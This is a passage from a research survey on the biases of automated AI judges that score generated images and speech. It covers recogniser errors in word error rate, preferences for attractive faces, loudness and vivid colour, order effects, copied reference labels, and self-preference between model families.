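| Gemini-3-Pro, matching both recordings to both replies | 91.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, matching both recordings to both replies | 83.1% | 79.4% |

People also found the single sentences difficult, so the judges' low scores on them are not evidence that the judges are worse than human listeners. On the conversations, however, every human participant scored at least 87.5%, and none of the eleven models exceeded 54.5%.

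The matching results show that the Gemini models could detect at least some of the differences in tone. They did much better when they received both recordings and both replies, perhaps because they only had to decide which recording sounded angrier. Real evaluations rarely provide such a contrast, so a matching test would make these judges look far more reliable than they are in normal use.

To find out where the judges went wrong, Miller and colleagues tested separately whether each judge could name the emotion in a recording and whether it could choose the right reply when the emotion was given in writing. With single sentences, Gemini-3-Pro still chose the wrong reply to the recording on 26% of the items where it had passed both tests. GPT-4o more often failed to recognise the emotion.

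Other studies also disagree about whether models are weaker at extracting details from the audio or at reasoning about them. *GSRM* (2026) concludes that the main problem for leading speech models is extracting fine details of tone. Kokkinis, Kakoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Audio-LLM System for Speech MOS Evaluation*, found both problems in Qwen2-Audio, an older open model. It was poor at telling slow speech from fast, and it sometimes described a voice as robotic and then gave it a high score. Its ratings had almost no correlation with listeners', but the correlation rose to as much as 0.25 when a separate text model turned its descriptions into scores.

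Further training on listeners' ratings helped more, bringing Qwen2-Audio's correlation to 0.65, compared with 0.43 for UTMOSv2. The training and test ratings came from the same collection, so Qwen2-Audio's advantage may be smaller on other voices.

### Words the recogniser gets wrong

To check whether a synthetic voice said the right words, developers usually have a speech recogniser transcribe it and then calculate the word error rate:

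word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the script

Word error rate gives every word the same weight. In a ten-word instruction for taking medicine, leaving out "not" adds 10 percentage points, the same as leaving out "the". For this reason, Yang and colleagues warn that word error rate does not directly measure how well listeners understand a message.

The result also includes the recogniser's own mistakes. In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) measured these by running a recogniser on human readings of 500 sentences that they also gave to two synthetic voices. It missed 1.5% of common words in the human recordings, but 32.9% of very rare ones, which occur less than about once in three million words. On a second set of recordings, with more names and numbers, it missed 66.7% of very rare words.

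Borodin and colleagues then checked the apparent errors with two other recognisers. They had eight recordings of every sentence for the F5-TTS voice and four for the Kokoro voice, and counted a word as an error only if the recogniser missed it in all of that voice's recordings of the sentence. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages for 380 very rare words.

| | F5-TTS | Kokoro |
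|---|---|---|
| Apparent errors according to the first recogniser | 83 | 95 |
| Words that no recogniser got right in the human recording | 53 | 55 |
| Words that another recogniser got right in the synthetic speech | 20 | 26 |
| Errors that remain | 10 | 14 |

More than half of the apparent errors were on words that none of the recognisers could transcribe even from a human voice, so these errors are poor evidence of a fault in the synthetic voice. Excluding these words lowered the apparent error rate from 10.1% to 3.4% for F5-TTS and from 13.4% to 4.7% for Kokoro. On that measure, about two-thirds of the apparent error came from the recogniser.

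The true share is uncertain. Adding recognisers can only lower the count, because a word no longer counts as an error once any of them transcribes it correctly. A recogniser can also transcribe a mispronounced word correctly from context, which hides the error. However, some of the remaining errors are only spelling differences, such as "Bessy" and "Bessie". With these removed, the error rate on very rare words was about 1.7% for each voice. Borodin and colleagues had not yet run a listening test to confirm which errors were real.

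Rare words were still the hardest for both voices. F5-TTS had no remaining errors on 7,889 common words, and Kokoro had three.

Borodin and colleagues found bias in a correction that ignores every word the recogniser misses in the human recording. The other two recognisers detected errors by the synthetic voices in 4–5% of the ignored words, compared with 0.2% of the rest. They also detected no error in about half of the words that the correction still counted as errors. A developer who used this correction would discard many of the words that the voices were most likely to get wrong.

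## Surface features that sway a judge

A judge may consistently favour loud voices or pretty faces. This preference rarely shows up in overall agreement figures, so researchers test for it separately.

### Changing one feature at a time

The test changes one feature of an output, keeps the rest the same and measures how far the judge's verdict moves. It then compares that with how far people's verdicts move:

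excess preference = judge's shift − people's shift

Suppose an evaluator makes the colours of 100 images more vivid, and the judge prefers the vivid version of 70. If people also prefer 70 of the vivid versions, the judge matches their taste. If people prefer only 50, the judge has an excess preference for vivid colour of 20 percentage points.

A correlation between vividness and the judge's scores doesn't show that the judge overrates vivid images, because people may prefer them too. Even a judge that ignores colour could produce the correlation if better generators happen to make more vivid images.

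To show that a surface feature sways a judge, a test must change the feature without affecting quality, and the scores must shift by more than they ordinarily vary between runs. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, checked both when they tested judges of edited images. When Gemini-3.5-Flash rated the same image twice, its scores for following the instruction differed by about 1.4 points out of 10, compared with 0.2 for Kimi-K2.5. A typical change of one point would therefore be strong evidence of an effect on Kimi, but on Gemini only if most of the changes went in the same direction.

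### Attractive faces

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, applied the first half of this test to faces. They used an image editor to strengthen or weaken one of 40 attributes at a time, such as a pointy nose or blond hair, in 100 photographs of celebrities. Editing each photograph at four random strengths per attribute produced 16,000 images. One attribute was "attractive", which the editor had learned from labelled photographs.

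| Learned scorer | Correlation between the "attractive" edit and the score |
|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 |
| PickScore | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 |
| MPS | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 |

Attractiveness had the strongest correlation, or tied for the strongest, for every scorer trained on human choices between images except ImageReward. It was not among the top five attributes for CLIP, which was not trained on such choices. This suggests that the preference for attractiveness came from the human choices.

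The editor may have left more visible flaws in the less attractive faces, so Mannering and colleagues also tested HPSv3 on unedited photographs. In each of two collections, its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35, which corresponds to about 12% of the variation in scores. Editing flaws can't explain that result, but differences in lighting or pose might.

People showed a similar preference. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces described as AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real faces, participants tended to rank those they found more attractive higher, even when the instructions asked about fidelity or quality. The effect was stronger when the instructions asked for their aesthetic preference. The instructions for ImageReward's annotators emphasised fidelity and the match with the text, which may explain ImageReward's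 weaker correlation.

To see how this could affect a leaderboard, Mannering and colleagues used the participants' choices to simulate 10,000 Elo rankings of real against AI-generated faces. When they selected attractive AI faces and less attractive real ones (average ratings of 68 and 34 out of 100), the AI faces led by about 124 points, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. When they selected real faces that were more attractive than the AI ones (64 and 54), the real faces led by only 12 points.

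The selection made the difference in attractiveness unusually large, so the 124 points do not estimate the error in any existing leaderboard. But replacing an automated judge with people would not remove the effect, because the simulation used human choices.

Mannering and colleagues also tried correcting the scores:

adjusted score = original score + β₀ × attractiveness + β₁

A separate model estimates attractiveness. The method chooses β₀ and β₁ so that the adjusted score depends as little as possible on attractiveness while staying as close as possible to the original. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, it reduced the correlation between HPSv3's scores and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction only suits prompts that don't mention attractiveness, since it would otherwise penalise a generator for doing what the user asked.

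### Prompts that ask for unattractive images

A preference for beauty is more clearly a mistake when the user has asked for something else. In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain, harsh exposure and similar effects. A language model wrote two captions for each photograph, one covering content and style and the other only content. An image generator then made a clean picture from the content-only caption.

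HPSv3 scored both images against the full caption, which only the photograph matched. It scored the clean picture 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. The gap was 13.2 points for photographs that looked like degraded film.

The two images also differed in other ways, and one was a real photograph, so the requested style may not explain the whole gap. A second experiment came closer to changing only one feature. Guo and colleagues generated happy faces and edited them to look angry, fearful or sad. They then gave each scorer a prompt describing the negative emotion and checked whether it gave the matching face the higher score. Random guessing would be right half the time.

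| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

BLIP is an older model that matches images with text and was not trained on preferences. Its results show that the emotions were recognisable. HPSv3 apparently gave more weight to a pleasant expression than to the prompt.

Scorers differ widely when a prompt asks for an unattractive image. In a test with 300 such prompts, CLIP chose the image that fitted the prompt 91% of the time, PickScore 85%, HPSv2.1 57% and HPSv3 38%. A vision-language model judged which image fitted, and its agreement with people had a kappa of 0.80.

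### Brightness, composition and colour

Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, found differences between HPSv2 and PickScore in the look they favour. They used each scorer's choices to train two generators that fill in missing parts of images, then had GPT-4 rate the results:

| Generator | Scorer used in training | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
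| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

Higher ratings mean brighter light, more complex compositions and more vivid colours. The differences are clear for BrushNet but small for FLUX.1 Fill. The ratings come from another automated judge.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright, complex and vivid images, and that PickScore does the opposite. Their check of the training data supports the first claim better than the second. They took 1,000 human choices from each scorer's training data and had GPT-4 rate the winning and losing images for brightness, composition and colour. In HPSv2's data, winners scored higher by 1.4 points for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for colour. In PickScore's data, winners and losers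 differed by less than 0.3 points on all three. PickScore may therefore neither reward nor penalise these features, and only appear to penalise them when compared with HPSv2.

### Bias or average taste?

Whether these preferences count as errors depends on what the score is for. If the people who rated HPSv2's training images tended to choose vivid ones, then HPSv2 correctly predicts their choices when it scores vivid images higher. Guo and colleagues accept this point and argue that the problem is applying one average taste to every user, not a technical failure of the scorers.

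The average may also leave out many people. According to Guo and colleagues, 89% of HPSv3's annotators were aged 18 to 40, and they had to pass a test of how closely they agreed with professional artists. HPSv3's developers then discarded the pairs on which annotators were divided, where unusual tastes would be most likely to appear.

Average human taste is a poor defence of a judge's preference when the score is supposed to measure something else. A benchmark of image fidelity should not reward a generator for drawing prettier people, even if most raters would. Average taste also doesn't justify a judge's choice of a happy face for a prompt about anger, unless people who had read the prompt would choose it too.

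A scorer can also exaggerate a preference it learned from people. Mannering and colleagues measured how the edited faces changed the scorers' judgments, but not how they changed people's, so their results don't show whether HPSv2.1 gives attractiveness the same weight as people do or much more.

### Marks added to an image

General-purpose vision-language judges have different weaknesses. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), eight of these models rated how well 500 images matched their instructions, before and after changes that should not affect the match. Writing the instruction across the image raised every judge's average score. For indoor scenes, GPT-4o's average rose from 1.14 to 1.64, and GPT-4.1's from 1.78 to 1.89. Drawing boxes around the main objects raised GPT-4o's average for the same scenes to 2.05.

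Brightening an image usually raised its scores slightly. A beauty filter raised the scores given by four of the eight judges and lowered those given by the other four. Telling GPT-4.1-mini to ignore superficial changes did not reduce the effect of brightening, which raised its scores by 5.9% without the instruction and 6.2% with it.

Hwang and colleagues did not measure how much the judges' scores varied between runs, so some of the smaller effects may be noise. Huang and colleagues later tested newer judges on edited images and did account for noise. Stronger colours never changed a judge's ratings by more than they ordinarily vary. A sticker covering at most 4% of the image had more effect than brightening or filtering the whole image, and tended to count against the image in pairwise comparisons.

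People who checked the images generally found that the sticker left the requested edit intact. But one of the three ratings was for preserving the details of the original picture, and a sticker can hide some of those, so a lower score on that criterion may be partly deserved.

### Loudness, length and emotion in speech

In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran the full test on speech with both automated judges and people. They made clips louder, replaced concise sentences with richer ones of the same meaning, or used recordings of the same speaker saying the same sentence with a different emotion. The table shows how often the changed clip won, with ties counted as half a win.

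| Change | Listeners | Average of five judges | Excess preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louder by 6 decibels | 61% | 58% | −3 points |
| Richer wording | 55% | 71% | +16 points |
| Happy instead of neutral | 41% | 53% | +12 points |
| Sad instead of neutral | 22% | 40% | +19 points |

The listeners' figures are approximate because they come from 15 people and 60 pairs. The 95% confidence interval for richer wording is 46% to 63%, which still excludes the judges' average.

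All five judges preferred a clip that was 6 decibels louder, which roughly doubles the height of the sound wave. Human listeners also preferred it, by about as much. Huo and colleagues still call this a shortcut, because turning up the volume does not improve a synthetic voice. As with attractive faces, the judges share a human preference that is irrelevant to what the test is meant to measure. Evaluators can avoid this by setting all clips to the same loudness first.

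Length alone did not explain the preference for richer wording. When Huo and colleagues padded the concise clip with silence, the longer version won only 41% of the time, and when they repeated the sentence, it won 46%. The richer clip still won 70% of comparisons with a padded clip of equal length. Telling Gemini-3.1-Pro to ignore length made almost no difference (70.1% before and 69.5% after).

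Sad speech has the largest excess preference in the table. The judges usually preferred the neutral version, but they disliked sad speech less than listeners did.

Pointwise scores often hid these preferences. SQ-LLM, a judge trained to assess speech quality, gave the normal and louder clips identical scores but preferred the louder ones 59% of the time when it compared them in pairs. The judges' written explanations did little to reveal the preferences either. UniSRM, another specialised judge, never mentioned loudness in the explanations that Huo and colleagues checked. It wrote about naturalness and prosody instead.

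### Hints in the prompt

The instructions that accompany an output can also sway a judge. When Huang and colleagues added a false statement that most evaluators favoured an edited image, all five judges raised all three of their ratings. In pairwise tests, every judge agreed less with people when falsely told that most evaluators favoured the image people had rejected, and more when the false statement favoured the image people had chosen. An evaluator who tells a judge which image most people favoured could therefore report better agreement without having a better judge.

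Judges can also copy wrong reference answers. Park and colleagues, whose work on copied classifier labels appears above, also gave audio-language judges a wrong reference label for each recording. They tried the label in four positions in the prompt. The ranges below show how often each judge repeated it, from the least to the most influential position.

| Judge | Emotion identified from audio alone | Wrong emotion repeated | Wrong language repeated |
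|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 68% | 16–41% | 7–89% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 47% | 58–85% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 35% | 64–97% | 0–18% |
| GPT-Audio | 29% | 45–99% | 10–27% |
| Voxtral-Small | 17% | 4–25% | 4–11% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 13% | 18–57% | 9–33% |

A judge that guessed among the wrong answers would repeat the reference 14% of the time for emotion and 33% for language.

Most judges that could easily recognise the language ignored a wrong label for it. Audio-Flamingo-3 was an exception. It identified the language correctly 99% of the time without a label, but repeated the wrong label 89% of the time when the scoring instructions included it as a hint.

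A judge can avoid repeating a wrong reference without being accurate. Voxtral-Small rarely repeated the emotion given in a wrong reference, but it was right only 32% of the time when the reference was correct. It seems to have made little use of the reference in either case.

### The order of presentation

A pairwise judge may favour an output because of its position. Huang and colleagues found that swapping the two images reversed 60.9% of Qwen3.5's verdicts, while asking again in the same order reversed only 10.5%. Repeating a comparison in the same order is a poor check for order bias, because a judge can choose the same position every time.

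Judges differ in which position they favour. According to *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), the judge from *SpeechJudge* favours the second clip, and its accuracy changes by 29.4 percentage points depending on the correct clip's position. Qwen2.5-Omni favours the first clip. The effect can be small. *EditReward* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash was right on 55.3% of image pairs when the better image was on the left and 50.2% when it was on the right.

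Park and colleagues tested six audio judges on 40 pairs of clean and noisy recordings, and on 60 pairs that listeners had rated at least one point apart for naturalness. "Same position" is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the same position after the two clips were swapped, and so picked a different clip.

| Judge | Clean or noisy: same position | Accuracy | More natural: same position | Accuracy |
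|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 5% | 98% | 42% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 38% | 26% | 55% | 58% |
| Voxtral-Small | 60% | 60% | 87% | 48% |
| GPT-Audio | 97% | 51% | 76% | 52% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 100% | 50% | 87% | 53% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Gemini was the strongest judge on both tests, but the order of the clips affected its choices much more when they differed in naturalness. Order bias probably increases when the difference is hard for a judge to hear. The size of the quality gap can't fully explain this, because the natural and unnatural clips were 1.7 points apart on average, a large difference on a five-point scale.

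A judge's order bias also varies between tasks. Audio-Flamingo-3 always chose the same position when comparing clean and noisy clips, but did so on only 10% of pairs when asked to tell angry speech from neutral speech. The bias also depends on whether the two clips are joined into one recording, as Park and colleagues usually did, or supplied separately. Supplying them separately cut GPT-Audio's same-position rate on clean and noisy clips from 97% to 61%, without improving its accuracy, but raised Gemini's rate on a voice-matching test from 17% to 100%.

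Judging each pair in both orders cancels out the advantage of position, since each output appears once in each place. If a judge chooses the same position in both orders, it is right once and wrong once. Its accuracy over both orders is therefore

accuracy = 0.5 × L + a × (1 − L)

where L is the share of pairs decided by position and a is the accuracy on the rest. For Gemini's naturalness verdicts, 0.69 = 0.5 × 0.42 + a × 0.58, which makes a about 0.83. Gemini was thus fairly accurate when it chose the same clip twice, but this happened on only 58% of pairs.

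Evaluators differ in how they decide the remaining pairs. *GenArena* counts every conflict as a tie. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) lets the judge answer "tie". If the judge picks a winner in one order and a tie in the other, the winner stands, and only opposite winners produce a tie. This rule keeps more verdicts but accepts some that the judge gave in only one order.

When a judge sees each pair in both orders and conflicting verdicts count as half a win for each generator, order bias pulls results towards an even split, as random errors do. If one generator should win 70% of comparisons but position decides 60% of the judge's verdicts, that generator scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 58%.

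Swapping the order doesn't correct a judge's preference for features of the outputs themselves. Hwang and colleagues averaged both orders in their pairwise tests, and their altered images still overtook unaltered rivals in four of five categories. In a more extreme case, Qwen3-Omni-Instruct chose the same clip in both orders for 62% of the pairs of clean and noisy clips, but the figures in the table imply that it chose the noisy clip in nearly nine out of ten of those pairs.

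## Do judges favour their own model family?

Google and OpenAI make widely used judges and some of the generators those judges score. If an OpenAI judge gives OpenAI's images higher scores than Google's, the scores alone don't show whether the judge favours its own family or OpenAI's images are better.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a judge's score as the sum of quality and bias, so separating them requires a second measurement. In one of the paper's tests on text, the language model Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to a rival's 52.3% of the time, while a panel of three other models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. Qwen's mild preference for its own answers therefore doesn't show a bias towards them, and if anything, Qwen underrated them.

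### Comparing two judges

One remedy, called difference-in-differences, uses two generators and a judge from each family. Each score has three parts:

score = quality of the generator's images + leniency of the judge + the judge's lean towards that generator

For each judge, subtracting one generator's score from the other's removes the judge's leniency, which affects both scores equally. Subtracting one judge's result from the other's then removes the difference in quality between the generators, because both judges scored the same images, and leaves only any bias the judges have towards either generator.

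*MDMR-Bench* provides the necessary scores, out of 100, because it ran its checklists with judges from both companies:

| Judge | GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | Nano Banana Pro (Google) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 86.37 | 81.18 | 5.19 |
| Gemini-3-Pro (Google) | 88.79 | 85.1 | 3.69 |

Both judges put OpenAI's generator first, but its lead is 1.5 points larger under OpenAI's GPT-5.4 than under Google's Gemini. This gap measures only the difference between the two judges' leanings, so it doesn't show which judge is right. GPT-5.4 might favour OpenAI's images by 1.5 points while Gemini is neutral, Gemini might favour Google's images by 1.5 points while GPT-5.4 is neutral, or both might favour OpenAI's images, with GPT-5.4 favouring them by 1.5 points more.

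The benchmark's other generators show how much the judges differ when family plays no part. GPT-5.4 scored every generator lower than Gemini did:

| Generator | GPT-5.4's score minus Gemini's |
|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | −2.4 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | −2.4 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | −3.9 |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | −2.8 |
| Seedream 5.0 | −4.1 |
| FLUX.2 | −2.9 |
| BAGEL | −2.3 |
| Seedream 4.0 | −2.3 |
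| Qwen-Image-Edit | −2.0 |
| OmniGen2 | −0.6 |

GPT-5.4 scores images lower than Gemini does, by an average of 2.4 points for the six generators from other developers, 2.4 for OpenAI's two and 3.4 for Google's two. If each judge is neutral towards the rival company's images, Gemini favours Google's by about a point and GPT-5.4 doesn't favour OpenAI's at all. This is weak evidence, because the gap ranges from 0.6 to 4.1 points across the six unrelated generators. The same comparison between the two versions of Seedream gives a relative lean of 1.8 points, more than the 1.5 points for the OpenAI and Google pair.

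Human ratings of both companies' images could show which judge is inaccurate. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) makes this kind of comparison between judges and human labels for text. The human ratings in *MDMR-Bench* can't show this because they cover Nano Banana Pro but no OpenAI generator. Gemini-3-Pro also generated the checklist questions that both judges answered, so changing the judge would not remove any advantage those questions gave Google's images.

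The same calculation gives the opposite result on *VIF-Bench* (2026), which also tests images made from several reference pictures. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 led Google's Nano Banana Pro by 0.42 points when OpenAI's GPT-5 was the judge, and by 0.85 when Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was. No score on the test exceeded 9.74.

Judges can also disagree about a generator for reasons unrelated to family. In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), one system drew scientific diagrams with OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro ranked it first, with a score of 56.5, while OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra ranked it last, with 18.3. The diagrams often had small errors, such as disconnected arrows, which GPT-6-Astra treated as disqualifying and Gemini overlooked. Difference-in-differences would show this as a strong bias against OpenAI by its own judge, although the cause was how strictly each judge treated these errors.

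### Judging captions and other text

The most extensive evidence of self-preference among vision-language models comes from image captioning. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models with a method they call Philautia-Eval. Each model wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, which produced 1,296,000 scores.

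The method extends difference-in-differences to a table of 12 judges and 12 caption writers. Each entry begins as a judge's average score for one writer, and two steps of standardisation follow:

1. For each judge, subtract its average over the 12 writers and divide by the standard deviation. This removes differences in leniency and in how widely judges spread their scores.
2. For each writer, do the same across the 12 judges. This removes the writer's general quality, since good captions tend to get high scores from every judge.

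Suppose there are only four judges, and after the first step their scores for model A's captions are 2.0 (from A itself), 1.2, 1.0 and 0.6. All four are positive, so A writes better captions than most. The average is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.51, so A's score for itself becomes (2.0 − 1.2) / 0.51, or about 1.6. A positive result means a model's score for its own captions was higher than the average of the other judges' scores.

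All 12 models had positive results, both with and without the reference captions. If each result were equally likely to be positive or negative, and independent of the others, the chance of 12 positive results would be 1 in 4,096. With references, the results ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B. Removing the references raised GPT-4o's result from 0.55 to 1.08 and lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's from 2.64 to 1.84.

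These figures are in standard deviations, so they don't show how many points a model adds to its own score. If the other judges agree closely, a small difference in points can produce a large figure. One unusual judge can also distort the figures. LLaVA-1.5 scored Qwen2.5-VL's captions so low that it increased the spread among judges and made Qwen's self-preference look smaller. Without LLaVA-1.5, Qwen's figure rises from 0.49 to 0.93.

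Related models also tended to favour each other. Among four models built on Qwen, 9 of the 12 scores for one another's captions were positive, the second-highest count of any group of four in the study. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, one of which reuses part of its network and some of its training data. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, from different companies, also strongly favoured each other, so a shared developer is only a rough guide to which models will do so.

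Koyama and colleagues suggest that self-preference arises because a model writes word sequences to which it assigns a high probability, and assigns them a high probability again when it judges them. Earlier research on text found that judges overrate such sequences. Another possible cause is that a model repeats its mistakes when it judges its own output. Gemini-2.5-Pro mistook some wood for beehives in one image and described a beekeeper who wasn't there. As a judge, it gave this caption a perfect score, while most of the other judges scored it below their own averages. It may have misread the image the same way both times.

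Self-preference also seems to be large when models judge diagrams that they produced by writing code. In *EduIllustrate* (2026), five models wrote illustrated explanations of 20 school problems, including the code that drew the diagrams. Two of the five also acted as judges:

| Writer | Gemini 3.0 Pro as judge | GPT-5 as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 88.8% | 79.6% | −9.2 points |
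| Kimi-K2.5 | 81.2% | 78.8% | −2.4 points |
| Qwen 3.5-35B | 67.8% | 74.6% | +7.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.4% | 72.8% | +9.4 points |
| GPT-5 | 61.2% | 81.8% | +20.6 points |

*EduIllustrate* concludes that Gemini's self-preference is less than half of GPT-5's, because Gemini scored itself 9.2 points higher than GPT-5 scored it, while GPT-5 scored itself 20.6 points higher than Gemini did. That comparison ignores that GPT-5 was the more lenient judge, scoring the three unrelated models 4.7 points higher on average than Gemini did. After adjusting for this, their self-preference is nearly the same, at about 16 points for GPT-5 and 14 for Gemini. Both estimates are rough, because there were only 20 problems and the gap between the two judges' scores varied by almost 12 points across the three unrelated models.

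Findings for text alone are mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but the reverse in Llama 3 8B. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) found that five older models favoured model-written text in general but had no detectable preference for their own.

### A panel of judges

To reduce self-preference, Koyama and colleagues combined several judges into a panel called Pomms. They chose the members and their weights so that the combined score would predict human ratings of captions. The version they examined most closely has five members: GPT-4o, InternVL2.5-8B, Eagle2-9B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and DeepSeek-VL2.

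Without reference captions, the 12 models' leans towards themselves ranged from 0.86 to 3.03, while the panel's leans towards the same models ranged from −0.90 to 0.67. The panel matched one set of human ratings slightly better than GPT-4o did alone (a Kendall's tau of 0.564 against 0.561) and another slightly worse (0.590 against 0.615).

A smaller panel may be a better compromise. GPT-4o, InternVL2.5-8B and Eagle2-9B together scored 0.566 and 0.627 on the two sets, better than GPT-4o alone on both, and had much less self-preference than any single model. Two judges may be too few, since GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-8B together had more self-preference than GPT-4o alone.

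A panel reduces self-preference because each member contributes only part of the score and the others may not share its lean.

### Images made by another network

Koyama and colleagues tested captions, which are text, and their proposed cause may not apply to generated images. When a separate network makes an image, the judge has written none of the output, so there is no word sequence to which it could assign a high probability. *UniVBench* (2026) similarly argues that self-preference should not apply to its video evaluations because its judges and generators differ in design and training data, but it did not test this.

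Image generators and judges from the same company may also be less separate than they look. Google's name for Nano Banana Pro is Gemini 3 Pro Image, for example, and the generator may share components or training data with Gemini judges. A company could also use its own vision-language model to select or describe the pictures used to train its image generator. Either could make the judge prefer the kinds of images that the generator tends to produce.

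Some indirect evidence suggests that models don't have special insight into their own family's images. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) asked models to count features in altered pictures of animals and logos. GPT models had no substantial advantage on the logos, which GPT-4o had generated, and the results for Gemini models on Gemini's animal pictures were similar. The study tested counting, so it doesn't show whether models prefer their own family's images.

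Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) tested for family preference more directly in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*. They had image editors alter 40 clear-day photographs from car-mounted cameras by adding fog, rain or snow, or by turning day into night. Three judges then accepted or rejected each result based on whether the new conditions looked real and the rest of the scene was unchanged.

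Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher than average on images edited by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It accepted 65% of the rain scenes, for example, compared with 87% across all three judges. GPT-4o's acceptance rates for OpenAI's edits were within about one percentage point of the three-judge average in all four conditions. Ruck and colleagues found no favouritism and described Gemini as self-critical.

The evidence against favouritism is stronger than the evidence for self-criticism, because Gemini was strict with every editor:

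| Image editor | Accepted by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Accepted by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 85.0% | 99.7% | −14.7 points |
| Gemini | 74.4% | 98.1% | −23.7 points |
| OpenAI | 62.5% | 97.5% | −35.0 points |
| Flux | 38.1% | 74.8% | −36.7 points |

Gemini's acceptance rate was lower than the other two judges', by 24 points for Google's edits and by an average of 29 points for the other three editors'. The smaller gap for Google is not reliable evidence of favouritism, because the other two judges accepted nearly everything from the top three editors, which left little room to measure differences between those editors.

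Family preference did not affect the ranking. Qwen and Gemini stayed ahead of OpenAI and Flux when Ruck and colleagues excluded every case where the judge and editor came from the same company. The four editors also kept the same order whether the scores came from Gemini alone, the other two judges, or all three. No people rated the images, so the study can't show whether Gemini was too strict or the other judges were too lenient.

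### Choosing and grading speech with related recognisers

The clearest case of family preference comes from speech. In best-of-N selection, a developer generates several recordings of a sentence, has a speech recogniser transcribe them, and keeps the one whose transcript best matches the script. A second recogniser then usually measures the word error rate of the chosen recordings.

Yu and Kang (2026), in *Best-of-N TTS Evaluation is Confounded by ASR Family Alignment*, tested what happens when the speech recogniser used to choose a recording is related to the one used to grade it. They generated three recordings of each of 1,127 sentences with F5-TTS. To choose among the recordings, they used wav2vec 2.0 and two sizes of Distil-Whisper, a compressed version of Whisper. They then graded the choices with larger recognisers from the Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT families.

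Yu and Kang measured how much of the possible improvement each choice achieved:

share achieved = (error of the first recording − error of the chosen one) / (error of the first recording − error of the best one)

The speech recogniser used for grading determines which recording counts as best. With Whisper as the grader, for example, the first recordings had an average error rate of 2.04%, and always choosing the best recording would have lowered it to 1.42%.

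| Recogniser that chose | Graded by Whisper | Graded by wav2vec 2.0 | Graded by HuBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distil-Whisper, large | 26.0% | 18.2% | 27.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 7.9% | 26.1% | 27.1% |
| Distil-Whisper, small | 0.0% | 6.8% | 22.6% |

When Whisper graded the recordings, the large Distil-Whisper appeared more than three times as effective as wav2vec 2.0. When wav2vec 2.0 graded the same recordings, its smaller relative did better than Distil-Whisper. HuBERT, which belongs to neither family, rated the two equally. This suggests that the two models were about equally good and that Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 each favoured the choices of their own relative.

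The differences are large as shares of the possible improvement but small in absolute terms. The error rate measured with Whisper was 1.88% for the large Distil-Whisper's choices and 1.99% for wav2vec 2.0's, a difference of about one word in a thousand. A gap that small can still matter, because modern speech generators often differ by only a few words in a thousand.

One likely explanation is that related speech recognisers mistranscribe the same words. If both often mistranscribe a certain pronunciation, filtering with the first will remove recordings that contain it, and the second will then count fewer errors in those that remain. A listener might have heard nothing wrong with the rejected recordings.

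Shared family does not explain every result, however. The small Distil-Whisper's choices showed no improvement when Whisper graded them, and did better with both unrelated graders. Yu and Kang also compared how recognisers represent sound internally. The small Distil-Whisper and a medium-sized Whisper had almost identical representations (a similarity of 0.98 out of 1), but their error rates for different selection methods tended to move in opposite directions (a correlation of −0.52). Shared training or ancestry may therefore matter in ways this similarity measure doesn't capture.

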